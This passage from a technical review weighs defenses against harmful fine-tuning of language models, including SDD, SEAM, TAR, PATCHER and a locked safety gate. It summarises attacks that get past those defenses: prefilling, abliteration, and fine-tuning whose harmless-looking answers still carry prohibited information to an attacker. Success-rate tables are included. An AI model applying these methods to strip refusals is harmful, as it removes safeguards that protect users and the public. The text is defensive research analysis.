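Finally, the provider can filter a model's answers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can end access to every customized copy at once, as OpenAI does when it shuts down a base model and the models fine-tuned from it, but no one can revoke weights that people have downloaded.

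### Checking examples one at a time

Screens and output filters often judge each example separately. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows a basic limit of this approach. Even when every training example is harmless and typical of the model, and every later answer looks harmless, the answers can convey prohibited information to an attacker who knows how to read them. Such attacks worked on OpenAI's service and mostly got past a stricter monitor that Davies and colleagues built.

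They don't consider the attack the most practical one available, and they tested it only on multiple-choice questions and only against checks that don't compare examples with one another. But comparing examples may not be an easy fix, because a training file can be very large and an attacker can mix in unrelated material.

Projection works on updates instead of text, so this limit doesn't apply to it directly, but it may not stop these attacks either. A projection defense is meant to preserve refusals, and these attacks don't need the model to give an answer that a classifier would mark as unsafe. The attacker could get the information while HS stayed at its starting value. The main tests of projection defenses don't cover this case, and covering it would require a different measure of success.

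### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On July 2, 2026, it stopped accepting new jobs from organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will stop accepting them from all remaining customers on January 6, 2027. In June 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano as the base models for supervised fine-tuning. It will shut down the first two, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027, so a customer who trains one of them on the last possible day will normally have it for about a week.

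Customers choose the training file, the base model, the training method and other job settings, including the number of passes, the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate. A file needs at least ten examples, but this minimum doesn't stop an attacker, since Qi and colleagues did serious damage with ten identity-shifting examples.

Microsoft still offers fine-tuning, and its February post *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) promotes it to businesses through the company's Foundry platform. An earlier Microsoft post (2025) describes choosing a base model, pausing and resuming a job, and copying a finished model between Azure regions. The evidence for managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude is weaker because it comes from Tessl, a company that sells software tools, not from Google or Amazon.

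OpenAI's guide doesn't mention projection, and the only safeguards in Microsoft's documentation are screening and testing. Either company may still use it, because customers only get access to the finished model and couldn't easily tell whether the provider had projected the fine-tuning updates.

### Building the defense into the weights

A developer that releases a model's weights has to build any protection into them beforehand. *SDD* (Chen, Lu et al., 2025) explains that attackers can retrain an open model with any data and any loss function, so rules about how they should train it have no effect.

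One approach, self-degraded defense (SDD), is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It teaches the model to answer each harmful question with a good answer to an unrelated one, such as how to make coffee. Harmful fine-tuning makes those good answers less likely, and Chen and colleagues expect the model's general ability to fall as well. They report that the method works in their experiments, but they prove only that general ability falls under some conditions, not that a model trained with SDD meets those conditions.

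SEAM, another self-degrading method, trains the model until the gradient for harmful answers points against the gradient for useful ones. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5. A small gradient step that lowers the harmful loss by 0.01 then raises the useful loss by about 0.005. SEAM deliberately creates the kind of gradient conflict that SafeGrad removes, but it can do so only near the released weights. As the attacker's training moves the model away from those weights, both gradients change. The developer can't correct them at every step, whereas a provider running SafeGrad could.

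The other approach is adversarial training, in which the developer simulates an attack and trains the model to stay safe after it. TAR does this with a short simulated attack at each stage. PATCHER, described in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, runs a longer attack, records the total change δ that it makes to the weights θ, and then minimizes

α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

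L is the loss on safe answers. The first term rewards a model for staying safe after the attack and the second for being safe before it, with α setting the balance. Simulating a long attack takes a lot of compute, so PATCHER reuses each δ for several steps.

The table shows how often a small Qwen model gave harmful answers to prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, after an attacker trained all its weights. The baseline had only ordinary safety training.

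| Attacker's data | Baseline | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part of BeaverTails | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Harmful part of PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

The paper's headline figure, a 67.5% reduction in attack success, comes from the first row. The reduction in the third row is only 6%, so PATCHER's effectiveness depends heavily on the data. TAR did worse than having no special defense.

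### Simple attacks on open-weight defenses

Zloczower and colleagues had already found that none of six such defenses fully held up under longer training. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that an attacker may not need to train the model at all.

They tested two well-known attacks, prefilling and abliteration. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer so that the model continues instead of refusing. Abliteration edits the weights to remove a direction linked to refusal. It is also a projection, but the person holding the weights uses it to delete refusals instead of protecting them. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful prompts.

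| Defense | Prompts | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | BeaverTails | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| Ordinary safety training | AdvBench | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| Ordinary safety training | HarmBench | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| SEAM | BeaverTails | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| SEAM | AdvBench | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| SEAM | HarmBench | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| TAR | BeaverTails | 5% | 9% | 26% |
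| TAR | AdvBench | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| TAR | HarmBench | 29% | 27% | 33% |

According to the paper's summary, the attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% figure is for a one-billion-parameter Llama model with TAR. TAR is an exception to the starting rate of below 10%, because it gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench prompts even with no attack.

In the abliteration tests, Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of the model and counted a prompt as a success if any version gave a harmful answer. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of refusals as harmful and its errors were independent, 96 refusals would produce at least one false success 62% of the time. Errors on the same prompt are unlikely to be independent, but the best-of-96 figures could still be too high.

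A stricter count supports the main finding in most cases. Kuo and colleagues used separate prompts to choose one edited version, then tested only that one. Against SEAM, it succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails prompts and 84% of AdvBench prompts, but only 8% of HarmBench prompts. With five versions, the HarmBench figure rose to 90%. Against a single version, TAR held up better than SEAM on BeaverTails (6%) and AdvBench (30%), but worse on HarmBench (40%).

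TAR's level of protection is harder to determine. The paper reports both 33% and 77% for the same full search on HarmBench. In another comparison on the same Llama model, abliteration succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails prompts against TAR, compared with 26% in the table. TAR also made the model less capable, lowering its accuracy on a general-knowledge test to 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model and 63.0% with SEAM.

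Kuo and colleagues argue that these defenses suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. They propose abliteration-resistant tuning, which simulates abliteration's weight edit during training. Adding it to TAR lowered abliteration's success rate on the Llama model from 83% to 67%, and that of harmful fine-tuning from 50.4% to 43.0%, but both attacks still often succeed.

The study covers Llama models with up to eight billion parameters and smaller Qwen and Gemma models. Kuo and colleagues trained the defended versions themselves. The study doesn't test projection defenses, but it suggests that keeping the weights closed protects against more than retraining. Customers of a hosted model can't edit its weights, and the provider decides whether they may write the start of its answers.

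### Locking part of the model

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider releases most of the weights for anyone to train but locks a small safety component. This "unidirectional safety gate" sits after the last layer and is meant to stop harmful examples from changing earlier layers.

The gate has two parts. Let h be the hidden state, written as a row of numbers, and let M be a projector onto the directions that the provider's stored harmful examples don't use. The first part multiplies h by

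s = hMhᵀ

The second part undoes that scaling, so the model's answers stay the same. For example, if the stored harmful state is (1, 0), M keeps only the second entry. For h = (3, 2), s is 4, so the first part produces (12, 8) and the second restores (3, 2). For the stored state, s is zero, so the first part passes no gradient back.

However, the second part can't recover a state that the first part has set to zero. Where s isn't zero, the two parts together return their input unchanged and, by the chain rule, pass the gradient back unchanged too. The practical version therefore uses an approximate null space and a separate rule that sets the gradient to zero when M leaves too little of h. Like the provider's P, this rule works only if the training code applies it.

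Huang and colleagues give the attacker full control over the exposed weights, the data and the optimizer. They rule out attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the locked component, arguing that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. But the gate is designed not to affect the model's answers, so the model can work without it, and the defense depends on how hard the gate is to remove.

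Huang and colleagues suggest several ways to lock the gate, including freezing it, encrypting it and fusing it with neighboring computations. Freezing is a setting in the training program, so anyone who controls that program can turn it off. Encryption would have to keep the gate secret while it runs on the user's own computer. Fusion might make the gate harder to remove, but Huang and colleagues describe their work on it as a preliminary feasibility check.

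Even an intact gate has limits. An exact null space remained for only 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset. On the Llama model, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, it disappeared after roughly 4,700 to 9,200 tokens. This is indirect evidence that GuardSpace's 520 prompts would also leave no exact null space if GuardSpace stores every token, although it uses other layers and doesn't store answers.

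The approximate version can store more examples, but later training can move the model's hidden states out of the region the gate recognizes. Huang and colleagues fixed the gate's threshold, then trained a Qwen model on data unlike the examples used to set that threshold.

| Learning rate | Harmless examples that pass | Harmful examples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 79% | 100% |
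| Lowest | 78% | 100% |
| Middle | 59% | 100% |
| Highest | 100% | 0% |

The gate blocked 41% of harmless examples at the middle learning rate, which would make the model harder for honest users to adapt, and it blocked nothing at the highest rate. A provider that runs the training can rule out the highest rate, but someone who receives a partly locked model chooses the learning rate themselves. Huang and colleagues note that a fine-tuning service makes their central assumption easier to satisfy, because the provider has more control over the part that must stay locked.
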